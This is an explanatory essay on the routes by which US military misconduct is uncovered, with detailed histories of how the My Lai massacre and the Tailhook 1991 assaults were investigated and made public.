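# How major military misconduct scandals were uncovered

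## By what routes can misconduct in the armed forces come to light?

Military misconduct means crimes and abuses by members of the armed forces, from the killing of civilians and prisoners to bribery, sexual assault and the neglect of wounded soldiers. Some cases have become national scandals. American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. Naval aviators assaulted women at their Tailhook convention in Las Vegas in 1991. Guards abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and photographs of the abuse were published around the world in 2004. In 2020 a fellow soldier murdered Vanessa Guillén at Fort Hood, Texas. Accounts of the same case often differ on who brought it to light.

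The people best placed to see misconduct in an armed force are usually junior, and they must report it to superiors who may have ordered, tolerated or missed it. A private who sees a lieutenant beat a prisoner is supposed to tell a sergeant who works for that lieutenant. The private cannot simply resign, lives with the unit, and depends on the same superiors for promotion, leave and, in a war, safety.

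The United States has created several routes around this difficulty, and other countries have versions of most of them. How well each route works depends on whom its investigators answer to, whom they can compel to answer questions, and who decides whether outsiders can read their findings.

### Inside the services

Misconduct is ordinarily reported through the chain of command, the line of superiors through which orders go down and reports go up. A commander can order subordinates to explain what happened, though not to incriminate themselves, and can stop an abuse the same day. The commander answers to the next commander up and decides what to pass on. The public doesn't normally hear about complaints that a unit settles itself.

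A commander who wants a written account of the facts orders a command investigation and appoints an officer to conduct it. The 2016 edition of the U.S. Army's *Procedures for Administrative Investigations and Boards of Officers*, which the Army revised in June 2025, allows a commander at any level to order one. If an accident kills or permanently disables someone, a more senior commander normally has to order the investigation. The commander sets its purpose and scope in writing. The investigating officer generally has no subpoena power to force witnesses to appear. Commanders can order soldiers and federal civilian employees under their authority to testify, but contractors, retired soldiers and soldiers' families may decline.

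The finished report goes to an approving authority, generally the commander who ordered it. The approving authority is "neither bound nor limited by the findings or recommendations" and may approve them, reject them, or change them in keeping with the evidence. If the report contains sensitive material, nobody may release any part of it without approval from the commander who ordered it or from an official who handles freedom-of-information requests.

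Army rules include safeguards against conflicts of interest. A commander who is likely to be a witness may not order the investigation, and one whose own policies or decisions are in question should hand the matter to the next superior. The investigating officer must normally outrank anyone under investigation, and only a handful of top officials may order an inquiry into a general. But the rules on commanders' conflicts work only if the commander recognises the conflict and admits it. Scope is another weakness, because investigating officers should raise wider failures of leadership where relevant but normally need the commander's approval to go beyond the questions they were given.

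Starting an inquiry may also have become harder. South (2025), in *Army updates misconduct investigations will punish false accusations*, reported that officials who receive a complaint must now decide whether they have enough credible information before fact-finding begins. Soldiers who knowingly make false allegations, or who keep making frivolous ones, risk punishment. The Army wanted fewer investigations and wanted commanders to handle "everyday friction" by other means. However, Bracknell (2025), in *The Army's 'New' Investigative Standards Are Not New at All*, argued that these standards already existed.

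Serious crimes go to the military criminal investigators, the services' own detectives. The Army's are the CID, and the Navy's were the Naval Investigative Service (NIS), which the Navy renamed NCIS in 1992. These agents can search for and seize evidence with proper authorisation, and can question suspects after warning them of their right to silence. They are professional investigators, unlike an infantry major appointed as investigating officer for two weeks, but they may still work for an interested party. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Tailhook 91* (1992), the NIS had about 1,100 civilian investigators, but its commander was an admiral who reported to the Vice Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's second most senior officer. Investigators' files usually stay closed while a case is running, and outsiders see them later, if at all, through a trial or a freedom-of-information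 request.

An inspector general (IG) investigates complaints and audits the organisation. Each service has one at the top, and many commanders have one on their own staff. A service IG is outside the unit where the trouble happened but still works for that service's leaders. In *Inspector General releases updated regulation and guides* (Ruyle, 2020), Colonel Scott Kirkpatrick, then head of the Army's IG school, said that command IGs work "in support of the priorities of our Directing Authorities", meaning the commanders they serve. The Navy's IG also answered to a superior in 1991, when the Under Secretary of the Navy set the scope of the IG's Tailhook inquiry in writing and then narrowed it orally.

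Colonel William Wilson, who investigated My Lai for the Army's inspector general in 1969, described the powers of the job in American Heritage's *I Had Prayed to God That This Thing Was Fiction…* (2026). Wilson could order soldiers to appear and took sworn testimony, which a court reporter recorded word for word. But he had no subpoena power, so civilians, including men who had since left the Army, could refuse. The office received seven or eight new complaints each morning from the executive branch or Congress, and most of its work concerned procurement irregularities. Wilson's written instructions were to keep everything confidential until he had finished and reported his conclusions to his general. Such secrecy protects witnesses and later prosecutions, but it also means that an inspector general can establish the facts of a case without the public learning that it exists.

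The IG route, too, has changed recently. The U.S. Army's *Army Directive 2025-07 (Standardization of Investigation and Personnel Action Processes)* (2025) bars IGs from referring a complaint until they have found some credible evidence for it. In September 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a further memo, which Reuters' *'Assault on oversight'* (2025) described as aimed at halting spurious investigations. Hegseth complained that people had "weaponized" the system against officers. According to a protest letter from House Oversight Democrats (2025), the memo requires a judgment on credibility within seven duty days, bars inquiries into events more than a year old without compelling new evidence, and requires a progress report every fourteen days to the person under investigation. They warned that these reports would invite retaliation and witness tampering.

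### The Defense Department's inspector general

Congress created the modern federal inspectors general in 1978 and gave the Defense Department its own in 1982, so this route did not exist at the time of My Lai. The department's inspector general (IG) is outside the Army, Navy and Air Force, which makes the office the most independent of the internal channels for reporting misconduct. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* bars members of the armed forces, active or reserve, from holding the post. The IG can subpoena witnesses, including civilians whom a service IG could only ask to testify, but must use other means to get testimony from federal employees. The same law forbids reprisals against employees and service members who bring the IG a complaint in good faith.

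The independence of the Department of Defense Inspector General (IG) has limits. The Secretary of Defense may stop an inquiry that needs access to operational plans, intelligence or certain other sensitive matters if the Secretary judges that national security requires it. The IG must then inform committees of Congress within 30 days, and the Secretary must give them reasons. The President nominates the IG, subject to Senate confirmation, and can also dismiss the IG. President Trump did so in January 2025 (Shane, *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings*, 2025). The successor, Platte Moring, took office that December (DoD Office of Inspector General, *Platte Moring Assumes the Role of Department of Defense Inspector General*, 2025).

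An IG appointed in this way can still publish findings that embarrass the administration. In September 2026, Moring and two other IGs issued a report on the war with Iran that contained facts the administration had withheld, including munitions shortfalls that Hegseth had denied. Goldsmith (2026), in *Inspectors General Live!*, explained this mainly by a statute that requires a quarterly report on overseas operations of this kind, so Moring did not have to choose whether to write one. Goldsmith still judged IGs across the government to be weaker overall than before. The Defense Department's IG also examined Secretary Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal and concluded that it "created a risk to operational security", DefenseScoop reported.

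The Defense Department's inspector general also checks the other internal routes. In 1992 it reviewed the Navy's handling of Tailhook. In August 2026 the office, now called the DoW Office of Inspector General (2026) because the administration has renamed the department the Department of War, announced an evaluation of how commanders report the outcome of cases back to NCIS. Inspectors general also run hotlines, which let junior personnel report misconduct without going through their superiors. According to a former official's account in StratNews Global, the first complaint against a four-star admiral who was later sentenced to six years in prison for bribery was a tip to an IG hotline.

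### Courts, Congress, the press and families

A court-martial is a military criminal court that the public can usually attend. It can compel both civilians and service members to testify. For most of the period since My Lai, a senior commander decided whether to send a case to trial. Since the end of 2023, independent military prosecutors have made that decision for murder, rape and some other grave offences. A trial rarely uncovers misconduct, because somebody must already have found enough evidence to bring charges. It can put that evidence on the public record, but only as far as it bears on the guilt of the accused, so an officer who ignored a warning may never be mentioned.

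Committees of Congress, whose members answer to voters, can subpoena witnesses and documents and decide for themselves what to publish, apart from classified material. A single member, or the minority party on a committee, can ordinarily only make requests. In the letter from the House Oversight Democrats, for example, Robert Garcia and Adam Smith, the senior Democrats on two committees, asked Hegseth to hand over documents by 12 December 2025, but they had no subpoena to enforce the deadline. Requests from members can also prompt internal reviews. In May 2026 the DoW Office of Inspector General began an evaluation of how domestic deployments affect readiness because senators had asked for one.

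Reporters answer to their editors and cannot compel anyone to provide information. They depend on documents, freedom-of-information requests and whistleblowers (insiders who report misconduct internally, to a legislature or to the press). Reporters do control publication, whereas in most internal routes someone with a stake in the outcome decides what is published. Officials can still make reporting harder. In 2025 the Pentagon required journalists to pledge not to report information that it had not approved, and most news organisations refused to sign.

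Victims and families have the least formal power. They can file complaints, request records, call a member of Congress or talk to a reporter. Bereaved families also have a small role in the official process. A military briefing in the records of the Maine Legislature (2022) lists a presentation to the family alongside the criminal, safety and command investigations that may follow a soldier's death, but the Army decides what goes into that presentation. However, relatives do not depend on the Army for a career, and they have a reason to keep asking questions after others have moved to new postings.

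### Three dates and a claim

Because misconduct can come to light by many routes, deciding who uncovered a scandal is easier if the dates of three events are kept separate. The first warning is the earliest report of the misconduct to someone in the institution who had a duty to act. The effective inquiry is the first investigation that established the main facts. Public exposure is when the misconduct became widely known, which can be long after a brief official notice.

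In an invented case, a clerk at an Army depot notices in March that the fuel records are false and tells the captain, who promises to look into it but does nothing. In October a truck driver tips off the CID, whose agents seize the records, and by December they know which soldiers sold the fuel and to whom. The Army announces in two sentences that three soldiers face charges, and hardly anyone notices. The following June a newspaper obtains the file and reports that the captain had known for fifteen months. Congress then holds hearings.

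The clerk gave the first warning of the thefts in March. The CID began the effective inquiry in October and had the main facts by December, and the newspaper made the thefts public the following June. Each could fairly claim credit for uncovering them, and a historian who credits only one is also judging the Army. Judged by the nine months between the clerk's warning and the CID's results, the Army was slow, but its detectives had the facts six months before the newspaper's readers did. If the CID had opened its file only after the newspaper called, public exposure would have come before the CID's findings, and the newspaper would deserve much of the credit now due to the CID.

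A common claim about military scandals concerns that order. It holds that the institution receives warnings but fails to establish or act on the facts, and moves in earnest only when a reporter, a legislator or a family forces it to. In the strong form of this claim, public exposure comes first and causes the effective inquiry. In a weaker form, internal investigators may have had the facts first, but nobody with authority did much about them until outsiders knew. The depot case fits the weaker form and contradicts the strong one. Testing either form against real cases requires establishing all three dates for each case, and allowing for the possibility that the famous cases became famous because internal channels failed in them.

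## Who uncovered the My Lai massacre?

At about noon on 16 March 1968, the day of the killings, the first warning about My Lai reached an officer with a duty to act on it. That morning Charlie Company, under Captain Ernest Medina, had landed by helicopter beside a hamlet that American maps labelled My Lai 4, in the South Vietnamese village of Son My. The soldiers expected to fight a Viet Cong battalion but met no resistance. They killed several hundred people, nearly all old men, women and children. Army criminal investigators later estimated that 347 residents of that one hamlet had died.

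Medina's company belonged to Task Force Barker, a temporary battalion-sized unit led by Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker. Barker reported to Colonel Oran Henderson, who had just taken over the 11th Brigade, and Henderson reported to Major General Samuel Koster of the Americal Division.

### Thompson's complaint and Henderson's inquiry

Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson, a scout helicopter pilot in the division's aviation battalion, spent much of the morning flying low over the hamlet. He landed several times to help survivors, and once told his gunners to fire on American infantry if the soldiers shot at villagers he was trying to rescue. Back at base he told his company commander, Major Frederic Watke, what he had seen, and other airmen confirmed it. People in the room remembered the word "murder" and estimates of more than 100 dead. Those details come from the Army's later inquiry under Lieutenant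 General William Peers, which Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report* excerpts at length.

Watke took the complaint to Barker, whose own men were accused. Barker apparently responded with a radio order against unnecessary killing, but most of the victims were already dead. Later that day he told Watke that he could find nothing to support Thompson's story. Watke thought Barker was lying, but waited until ten that night to tell his own battalion commander, and the two waited until morning to tell Brigadier General George Young at division headquarters. Young told Koster at about noon on 17 March, a full day after Thompson had landed.

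The complaint became weaker as it moved up the chain of command. Watke and his battalion commander testified that they had told Young of "lots of unnecessary killing", but Young remembered hearing about a quarrel between airmen and infantry over some civilians caught in crossfire. Peers concluded that the generals had heard a toned-down account that still included indiscriminate killing.

Koster had already stopped the best chance of finding out what had happened. On the afternoon of the 16th, Henderson, who had seen some of the bodies from the air, ordered Charlie Company back into the hamlet to count the dead and find out how they had died. Koster overheard the order on the radio. Medina told him that 20 to 28 civilians had been killed, and Koster cancelled the order. The next day he assigned the investigation to Henderson, whose own brigade was under suspicion.

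Henderson began on 18 March by talking to Thompson and, according to other witnesses, two more airmen. He questioned Medina, whose answers left him "suspicious". That afternoon he gathered 30 to 40 of Medina's soldiers and complimented them on the operation. He then asked them as a group whether they had seen any atrocities, so a soldier who wanted to say yes would have had to accuse the men standing next to him. Henderson took one short flight over the area and, as far as Peers could establish, did nothing more. He then told Young and Koster that Thompson was the only person he could find who had seen anything unusual, and that artillery or helicopter fire had killed 20 civilians by accident.

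A second warning came from the local Vietnamese district chief, who wrote on 11 April that an American unit had reportedly killed more than 400 people in one hamlet of Son My and 90 in another. American advisers received copies. In response, Koster told Henderson to put his oral report in writing. Henderson's two-page report, dated 24 April, dismissed the allegation as Viet Cong propaganda and did not mention Thompson. Koster later testified that he had found the report unacceptable and had ordered a formal investigation. He and Henderson said that this investigation produced a report, but Peers found that nobody had ever written one.

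The sham inquiry also helped keep witnesses quiet. Medina told his men not to discuss the operation because an investigation was under way, and advised one of them, Michael Bernhardt, not to write to his congressman until it was over. Watke gave his airmen a similar instruction, apparently in good faith. Thompson also went to an Army chaplain, who told the division's senior chaplain, but the senior chaplain let the matter drop.

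### Ridenhour's letter

Ron Ridenhour had served in the 11th Brigade but not in Charlie Company. Hersh, in *Looking for Calley* (2018), recalled that Ridenhour had flown over the burned-out village a few weeks after the massacre. Ridenhour learned of the killings from friends, and in his letter, which Digital History reproduces, he explained who they were and when each had talked. In late April 1968 "Butch" Gruver described soldiers shooting villagers, including a wounded boy of three or four. Ridenhour did not quite believe it, so he looked for other men who had been there. Michael Terry and William Doherty confirmed the story and told him that they had killed some of the wounded. In June Sergeant Larry LaCroix said he had watched a lieutenant, whose name Ridenhour spelled "Kally", machine-gun three groups of people. In November Bernhardt, who had refused to take part, confirmed the rest.

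Bernhardt also told Ridenhour that he had kept silent because he faced nine more months in Vietnam after the massacre, and fighting "the acknowledged enemy" seemed dangerous enough. Ridenhour didn't have that worry once he was out of the Army, but friends repeatedly told him to forget about it, according to Time's *My Lai*.

Ridenhour dated his letter 29 March 1969 and asked for "a widespread and public investigation". He wrote that he had considered sending it to newspapers, magazines and broadcasters, but thought Congress was the proper body and did not want to further damage the image of American servicemen. Sources disagree about how many people received it and when. Colonel Wilson, the inspector general's investigator, listed the president, 23 members of Congress and four senior officials, 28 in all. Hersh wrote in 1969 that it went to the Army and 30 others, and Time reported that Ridenhour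 mailed the letters in April. The office of General William Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff, acknowledged its copy on 12 April.

Westmoreland passed the case to the Army's inspector general on 23 April. He had a personal stake in it because, as commander in Vietnam in March 1968, he had congratulated Charlie Company and a sister company, Bravo, on their "outstanding action". *The Massacre at My Khe 4* (Taylor, 2010) gives the figures on which that praise rested: the task force claimed 128 enemy dead but had captured only three weapons. Westmoreland later maintained such a gap was common in a guerrilla war, but Peers thought it should have prompted an immediate inquiry.

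### Wilson's investigation

Wilson had asked for the assignment, saying he was the office's only investigator with infantry combat experience. By his account in American Heritage, he hoped to find that the letter was wrong. The letter was all hearsay, so he needed to find the men who had talked to Ridenhour and then the men they had served with. He obtained the company's roster for 16 March 1968 and requested current addresses from the Army's locator files. He found Ridenhour by ringing directory inquiries in Phoenix, and interviewed him there on 29 April.

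Wilson then interviewed Ridenhour's five informants in eight days, in Utah, Colorado, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. He wore full uniform with his Purple Heart, and several men later said they might have told him less without it. The informants largely confirmed what Ridenhour had attributed to them, though some of it turned out to be second-hand. LaCroix added that someone in a helicopter had complained over the radio that the scene looked like "a blood bath". Wilson asked other witnesses about the radio call and learned the name of Hugh Thompson, whose complaint had by then been buried for more than a year.

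Thompson, who had no ties to Charlie Company, arrived in Washington on 11 June. Two days later he picked Lieutenant William Calley, one of the company's platoon leaders, out of a line-up. He also testified that he had spent 20 to 30 minutes telling Henderson about the bodies in the ditch. Another pilot and Thompson's door gunner supported his account of the killings. Henderson had already told Wilson that nobody had informed him of soldiers killing large groups of civilians, and remembered Thompson as a tearful, inexperienced young man.

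Wilson gave his witnesses no warning that their words could be used against them, an approach that worked until someone confessed to murder. He and the office's lawyer reasoned that he was there to establish facts and that a warning at the start would silence people. A court also could not use an unwarned witness's testimony against him.

Wilson had come to regard Paul Meadlo as the crucial witness. Another soldier said he had found Meadlo crying during the massacre, and that Meadlo told him Calley had made him shoot people. The next day a mine blew off Meadlo's foot and the Army sent him home, so he missed the weeks in which, in Wilson's experience, soldiers settle on a shared version of events. On 16 July, in a motel in Terre Haute, Indiana, Meadlo said that Calley had told him to kill about 80 villagers he was guarding, and that he had fired four or five clips into them. Wilson stopped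 him, sent him out of the room and telephoned the lawyer, who said to warn Meadlo and see whether he would repeat it. Meadlo answered "I don't care" and repeated it. The Army could not court-martial him because he had left the service, and he later testified against Calley under immunity.

Wilson reported his findings the next day. He and a court reporter had spent eleven weeks on the inquiry that established that a massacre had occurred. Military criminal investigators took over that month.

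### The charge and Hersh's stories

The Army charged Calley with murder on 5 September 1969, the day before he was due to leave the service. Time's *Miscue on the Massacre* reprinted the opening of the Associated Press item that followed. The seven-sentence item reported that an officer at Fort Benning, Georgia, faced a murder charge over the deaths of "an unspecified number of civilians" in Vietnam in 1968, although the Army's charge sheet listed 109 dead. Readers could not tell from the item whether Calley had killed a few people or a whole village. When a reporter asked Fort Benning about the case some weeks later, a press officer there guessed that Calley had shot two people in a bar.

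The Army had an argument for saying little, since publicity could prejudice a trial, but journalists did not press it to say more. The New York Times put the news on page 14, and the head of the Associated Press said that no newspaper or broadcaster had called to ask for details. Charles Black, the military reporter for the newspaper in the town next to Fort Benning, discovered much of the story but held it back until the Army announced its findings. According to Hersh, Ridenhour had also approached newspapers and magazines, and only one had replied.

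Seymour Hersh was a freelance reporter who had once covered the Pentagon. On 22 October a young lawyer, Geoffrey Cowan, gave him a tip that the Army was prosecuting a soldier for killing about 75 civilians. Hersh wrote in *Tracking Down Lieutenant Calley* (2024) that an officer on Westmoreland's staff let slip Calley's name while grumbling that Calley had killed nobody taller than his knee. Hersh used the name to find the September notice. An aide to the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee knew about the case and asked him not to write about it. Hersh suggested to Calley's lawyer that 150 people had died, and the lawyer angrily put the charge sheet on his desk. Hersh read it upside down and copied it while pretending to take notes. He then found and interviewed Calley at Fort Benning. Life and Look turned the article down, so a tiny agency called Dispatch News Service sold it to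 some 35 newspapers, which printed it on 13 November.

The massacre became public ten weeks after Calley was charged. The first article in the collection *I sent them a good boy and they made him a murderer* (Hersh, 1969) gave the figure of 109 deaths and disclosed that Army investigators had considered charging at least six other men. It also gave generous space to Calley's defenders, who called the deaths a result of combat. The second article, on 20 November, quoted Bernhardt and Terry describing deliberate murder. The same day, the Cleveland Plain Dealer printed an Army photographer's pictures of the dead. Within the week Meadlo had confessed again, this time to Hersh and on CBS television.

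Wilson had questioned all three of those men by mid-July, so Hersh was publishing what the Army already knew. He also wrongly reported that the pilot who tried to stop the shooting had died in action the next day. The pilot, Thompson, was alive and had testified in June. But the Army had told its witnesses not to talk, and without Hersh readers would have had to wait for a trial that nobody had yet ordered. The Army announced Calley's court-martial on 24 November, the day Meadlo appeared on television.

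### The Peers inquiry and the trials

Two days later, the Army's civilian secretary and Westmoreland ordered a different kind of investigation. In *Report of the Department of the Army Review of the Preliminary Investigations*, Peers (1970) described his task as judging whether the 1968 inquiries had been adequate and whether anyone had suppressed information. He asked for a distinguished civilian lawyer to join him, partly so that the public would accept the result, and was given two. His team questioned more than 350 witnesses, inspected the site and reported in March 1970.

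Peers found concealment at every level from company to division, though the motives varied:

- **Company.** Medina saw far more dead civilians than the 20 to 28 he reported, and blamed artillery and helicopters for them. None of his men reported the crimes.
- **Task force and brigade.** One entry in the task force's log recorded 69 Viet Cong killed inside the hamlet. Within an hour someone had changed the cause of death to artillery and moved the location 600 metres away. Barker later submitted an account of a hard-fought battle that Peers called "pure fabrication". Peers thought that Henderson's lies to his superiors had probably done more than anything else to hide the massacre.
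- **Division.** Koster and Young passed none of the allegations up, although standing orders required it. Peers judged that they probably believed they were hiding 20 to 28 accidental deaths.
- **Aviation battalion.** Watke and his commander were both convinced that a cover-up was taking place. They had many eyewitnesses under their command and took no sworn statements.

Another problem was that the rules required soldiers to report war crimes to their commanding officer but gave no clear guidance for cases in which that officer had taken part.

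Peers also established that Bravo Company had killed as many as 90 people that morning at My Khe 4, less than two miles from My Lai 4. The district chief had reported 90 deaths there in April 1968, but Taylor showed that the Americans did not respond until December 1969. Wilson had followed up Ridenhour's letter, which was about Charlie Company.

By the time anyone asked about the concealment, Barker was dead and nearly all the documents had vanished from the division's files. Six officers who had held key positions refused to testify. But many witnesses were eager to talk, and Peers concluded that any serious attempt to question them straight after the massacre in 1968 would have brought out everything.

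The Army charged fourteen officers over the concealment, according to Time's *Miasma of My Lai*, including Koster, who by then ran the military academy at West Point. Only Henderson stood trial, and a court-martial acquitted him in December 1971. The Army demoted Koster by one rank but dropped the charges against him because, according to Time's *A Star Is Lost*, it lacked evidence that he had meant to cover up a massacre. Time's *Medina Goes Free* reported that 25 men were charged over either the killings or the concealment, and that six were tried. Only Calley was convicted. In March 1971 a court-martial found him guilty of murdering 22 people and sentenced him to life, which reviewing authorities cut to 20 years and then to 10. He was free by 1974, after less than three years under house arrest. The Army released the main volume of Peers's report that year.

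### The press or the Army?

Hersh brought the massacre to the public's attention, but others had already established the facts. Wilson had Meadlo's confession in July, four months before Hersh's story, and the Army had charged Calley before Hersh received his tip. Hersh still popularly gets the credit. Within a month of his story, a student newspaper editor wrote in a note printed above Hersh's *Pinkville* (1969) that nobody had taken notice until he wrote.

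The Army's claim also has a weakness, because its inquiry began thirteen months late, after a former soldier had written to 23 members of Congress. The inspector general mentioned to Wilson that several of them were upset. Nobody can now tell how far the Army acted from conscience and how far from fear of what those members might do. One military source told Hersh that the Army knew it would "get clobbered on this at some point" and would look worse if it had prosecuted nobody. That is a single anonymous remark, but it suggests that the prospect of exposure was already influencing the Army before any newspaper had the story.

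The claim that institutions act only after exposure is therefore wrong about the killings, but it looks much stronger for the cover-up. Wilson had questioned Henderson in May 1969 and heard Thompson contradict him in June, yet the men Hersh's first articles named as under investigation had all been on the ground with Charlie Company. The Army ordered an inquiry into its own senior officers thirteen days after the first of those articles. The timing does not prove that publicity caused the order. Criminal investigators might eventually have worked their way up to Henderson, but they had shown no public sign of it.

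JURIST's *The My Lai Massacre Trial Archives* (2000) credits Thompson and Ridenhour rather than either institution. Thompson's complaint in 1968 uncovered nothing, through no fault of his, and became useful only when Wilson went looking for him. Ridenhour has the better claim to having uncovered the massacre, because his letter started the Army's investigation and he also helped Hersh. After publishing his first article, Hersh flew to California, where Ridenhour gave him the names and addresses of the witnesses for the next ones.

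## Why did the Navy's own investigation of Tailhook fail?

An Army colonel and a court reporter established the main facts of My Lai in eleven weeks. The Navy put far more into investigating what its aviators did to women at the Tailhook convention in a Las Vegas hotel in September 1991. Agents of the NIS, its detective service, interviewed some 2,100 people, spent more than 22,000 hours on the case and named three assault suspects. When the Defense Department's inspector general reinvestigated, the number of known victims more than tripled. The Navy's agents had asked about only one kind of offence and had questioned almost entirely junior officers. The officials who could have widened the inquiry worked for a Navy secretary who had attended the convention, as had the Navy's top admiral.

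### Coughlin's complaint

The Tailhook Association is a private club for naval aviators. About 5,000 people came to its 1991 convention at the Las Vegas Hilton, and the Navy flew some 1,600 of them there. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Tailhook 91 Part 1* (1992), only about 2,000 registered for the official programme. Many of the others came just for the parties, which squadrons and other units hosted in 26 suites on the third floor. Late each night, men lined the corridor outside the suites, forming what aviators called the gauntlet, and touched women who walked through. The touching ranged from pats that some women accepted to violent groping.

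Senior aviators had known for years that the parties got out of hand. After the 1985 convention, a vice admiral complained of a drunken melee and wrote that the Navy would "not condone institutionalized indiscretions", but the Navy kept supplying aircraft for the conventions. Three weeks before the 1991 convention, the Tailhook Association's president, Captain Frederic Ludwig, asked squadrons to watch for "late night gang mentality". In the same mailing, he advised them to use parachute bags to hide supplies the hotel prohibited.

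Lieutenant Paula Coughlin, a helicopter pilot, was the aide to Rear Admiral John Snyder, a former president of the association. She walked into the gauntlet at about 11:30 p.m. on Saturday, 7 September. In Retro Report's *She Rocked the Pentagon*, she described men knocking her to the floor and pulling at her clothes, and said she bit one who was reaching down her blouse. She first reported the assault the next morning, when she telephoned Snyder. Coughlin remembers him saying that was what she got for going down a hallway full of drunk aviators. Snyder denies saying it.

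Snyder promised to send letters about the assault up the chain of command, but according to Military.com's *The Tailhook Scandal* he had not delivered them by the end of September. Coughlin bypassed him and wrote to Vice Admiral Richard Dunleavy, who ran naval aviation from the Pentagon. Dunleavy immediately told the Vice Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Jerome Johnson, and on 11 October Johnson ordered the NIS to open a criminal investigation. The following month the Navy's top officer, Admiral Frank Kelso, removed Snyder from his command. The Los Angeles Times' *Sex Abuse Incident Brings Admiral Permanent Penalty* reported that a spokesman gave the reason as "a lack of timely action".

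### Ludwig's letter

Also on 11 October, the Tailhook Association (1991) sent squadron commanders a letter in which Ludwig called the convention the biggest and most successful Tailhook ever. He praised the seminars and the banquet, then turned to the $23,000 bill for damage, most of it for carpets. Next he wrote that he had five separate reports of men in the gauntlet abusing or molesting women, and that they had stripped clothing from a drunk, underage girl. Ludwig condemned all this, but his stated worry was that it put future conventions at risk.

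Somebody passed the letter to Gregory Vistica, a reporter at the San Diego Union, which published the story on 29 October. Newspapers across the country reprinted it, and Senator John McCain, a former naval aviator, demanded a high-level investigation that afternoon. The same day, Navy Secretary Lawrence Garrett ended all Navy support for the association and ordered the Naval Inspector General to examine abuses that were not crimes.

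The criminal investigation was already eighteen days old at the time of the leak, but the leak more plausibly started the wider investigation. Garrett told Ludwig that he had received a copy of the letter only the day before, so he might have acted without the newspaper, but the timing makes it hard to credit him with doing so.

### What the agents did not ask

Two NIS agents ran the case. They sent colleagues around the world "lead sheets" that summarised the case and listed the topics to raise with each witness. The sheets covered only assaults. Some witnesses also volunteered accounts of indecent exposure and other offences, but NIS managers did not widen the investigation to include these or make sure that the Naval IG heard about them promptly.

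Nearly all the witnesses held the rank of lieutenant commander or below. More than 30 serving admirals and Marine generals had been at the convention, but they wore civilian clothes like everyone else, so a young pilot might not have recognised one in a crowded corridor. Agents did not routinely ask witnesses whether they had seen any admirals or generals. Rear Admiral Duvall Williams, the NIS commander, later said he would have interviewed any admiral he had reason to think knew something about the assaults. The Department of Defense Inspector General pointed out that this reasoning was circular, because Williams's agents had taken no steps to find out whether any admiral did.

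Williams had a reason to interview one admiral. Barbara Pope, the assistant secretary responsible for personnel, suspected that the admiral knew about the gauntlet and asked Williams to pursue it. Williams replied that such an interview fell outside an assault investigation. The Naval IG, Rear Admiral George Davis, also pressed Williams, and eventually questioned the admiral himself. The Pentagon's investigators later confirmed that the admiral had first-hand knowledge of the gauntlet.

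The junior officers had little reason to talk. Nearly 1,500 said they had seen nothing improper, and even the Navy's top uniformed lawyer, Rear Admiral John Gordon, concluded that some of them were lying. The NIS never offered any witness immunity in return for full and truthful testimony. In the summer of 1992 the Navy drew up a list of 80 people for possible discipline. Many of the more senior officers on the list were there only because they had admitted seeing the gauntlet and described it.

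Williams was an odd choice to lead the investigation. Pope said he told her during a "screaming match" in a Pentagon corridor that many female Navy pilots were "go-go dancers, topless dancers or hookers". According to the case agent, he also said the NIS did not have "a fart's chance in a whirlwind" of solving the case. From December he repeatedly talked about closing it, and the final report went out before the agent had answers to all her leads. Several witnesses heard him say he was worried that the case would ruin the NIS's relations with naval aviators. Yet he also involved himself in small details, and phoned the agent several times while she was interviewing Coughlin.

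The Los Angeles Times' *Tailhook Investigator Was Suspended for Misconduct* reported that the NIS had already taken another agent off Coughlin's case after she complained that he had pressured her to date him. The NIS had previously suspended him for misconduct at a Marine base.

### Six people, part-time

Davis's investigation should have covered everything that the NIS left out. But the Under Secretary, Dan Howard, confined it to the Navy's "business relationship" with the Tailhook Association. About three weeks later, Davis proposed a large team to examine the culture of naval aviation, how commanders responded to the victims, and noncriminal misconduct. According to Davis, Howard said that Davis did not have the staff and should rely on NIS interviews. Howard did not remember the conversation.

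Davis had about 60 people, half of them in support jobs. He assigned six to Tailhook and treated the investigation as a side duty. Two of the six also worked on four routine inspections, each about two weeks long. Davis could have asked other inspectors general for help. A standing directive also required him to tell the Defense Department's inspector general that senior officials were involved, but he did not.

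The Naval Investigative Service (NIS) made things worse by withholding evidence from the team under Naval Inspector General George Davis. Davis's team needed NIS permission to interview anyone or look at a document. Interview notes had to pass through a regional office, NIS headquarters and a liaison officer before reaching the team, and several times they stopped arriving. This was partly due to an old quarrel, since Davis's office had finished a harsh inspection of the NIS in August 1991. Davis's team does not appear to have withheld evidence from the NIS. In April 1992 two Navy lawyers arranged a meeting between investigators from the two organizations, and Davis's team understood the full scale of the events for the first time. Within days the team leader learned that his people could not return to the NIS offices.

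Even with better evidence, Davis might not have named anyone. He recognised that most witnesses' attitude was "what's the big deal?", and he blamed the leaders of naval aviation in general for allowing the gauntlet. But he thought that questioning individual commanders would look like a "witch hunt" and distract from the cultural problem. He argued that no captain who had watched the same parties for years was going to change them. The Department of Defense Inspector General had some sympathy with this argument but rejected it, because the Navy had adopted a policy of zero tolerance for sexual harassment at least a year before the convention. The argument was also convenient for admirals, since it spread the blame so widely that none of them had to take responsibility.

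### Pope's objections and the missing interview

Howard, Williams, Davis, Gordon and Pope met roughly once a week from November to April. Pope complained throughout that the investigations were too narrow, that nobody was pursuing leads hard enough and that senior officials had not had to answer questions. She later told Retro Report that the men had treated the events as misbehaviour and "missed assault". Garrett believed that Howard, who chaired the meetings, was in charge, but Howard said afterwards that he had thought his job was to gather information and had felt "hamstrung" by legal objections.

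Another problem was that Garrett's legal assistant, who sat in on many of the meetings, continued to attend after somebody close to him became a suspect. Navy lawyers complained to Williams and Gordon, who saw no conflict of interest because everyone knew about the relationship. The Department of Defense Inspector General found no sign that the assistant's presence had damaged the case but thought that Williams and Gordon, as experienced lawyers, had no excuse for failing to remove him.

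On 28 April 1992 Pope told Garrett that the investigations were inadequate. Garrett ordered that nobody release the reports until he was satisfied with them, and left for Australia. Howard feared a leak, so he gave the reports to the press on 30 April. Staff of the Defense Department's IG met the five officials on 11 May and told them that senior officers should have been interviewed. When Garrett returned, Pope threatened to resign unless he did something about the commanders whose squadrons had hosted the worst suites.

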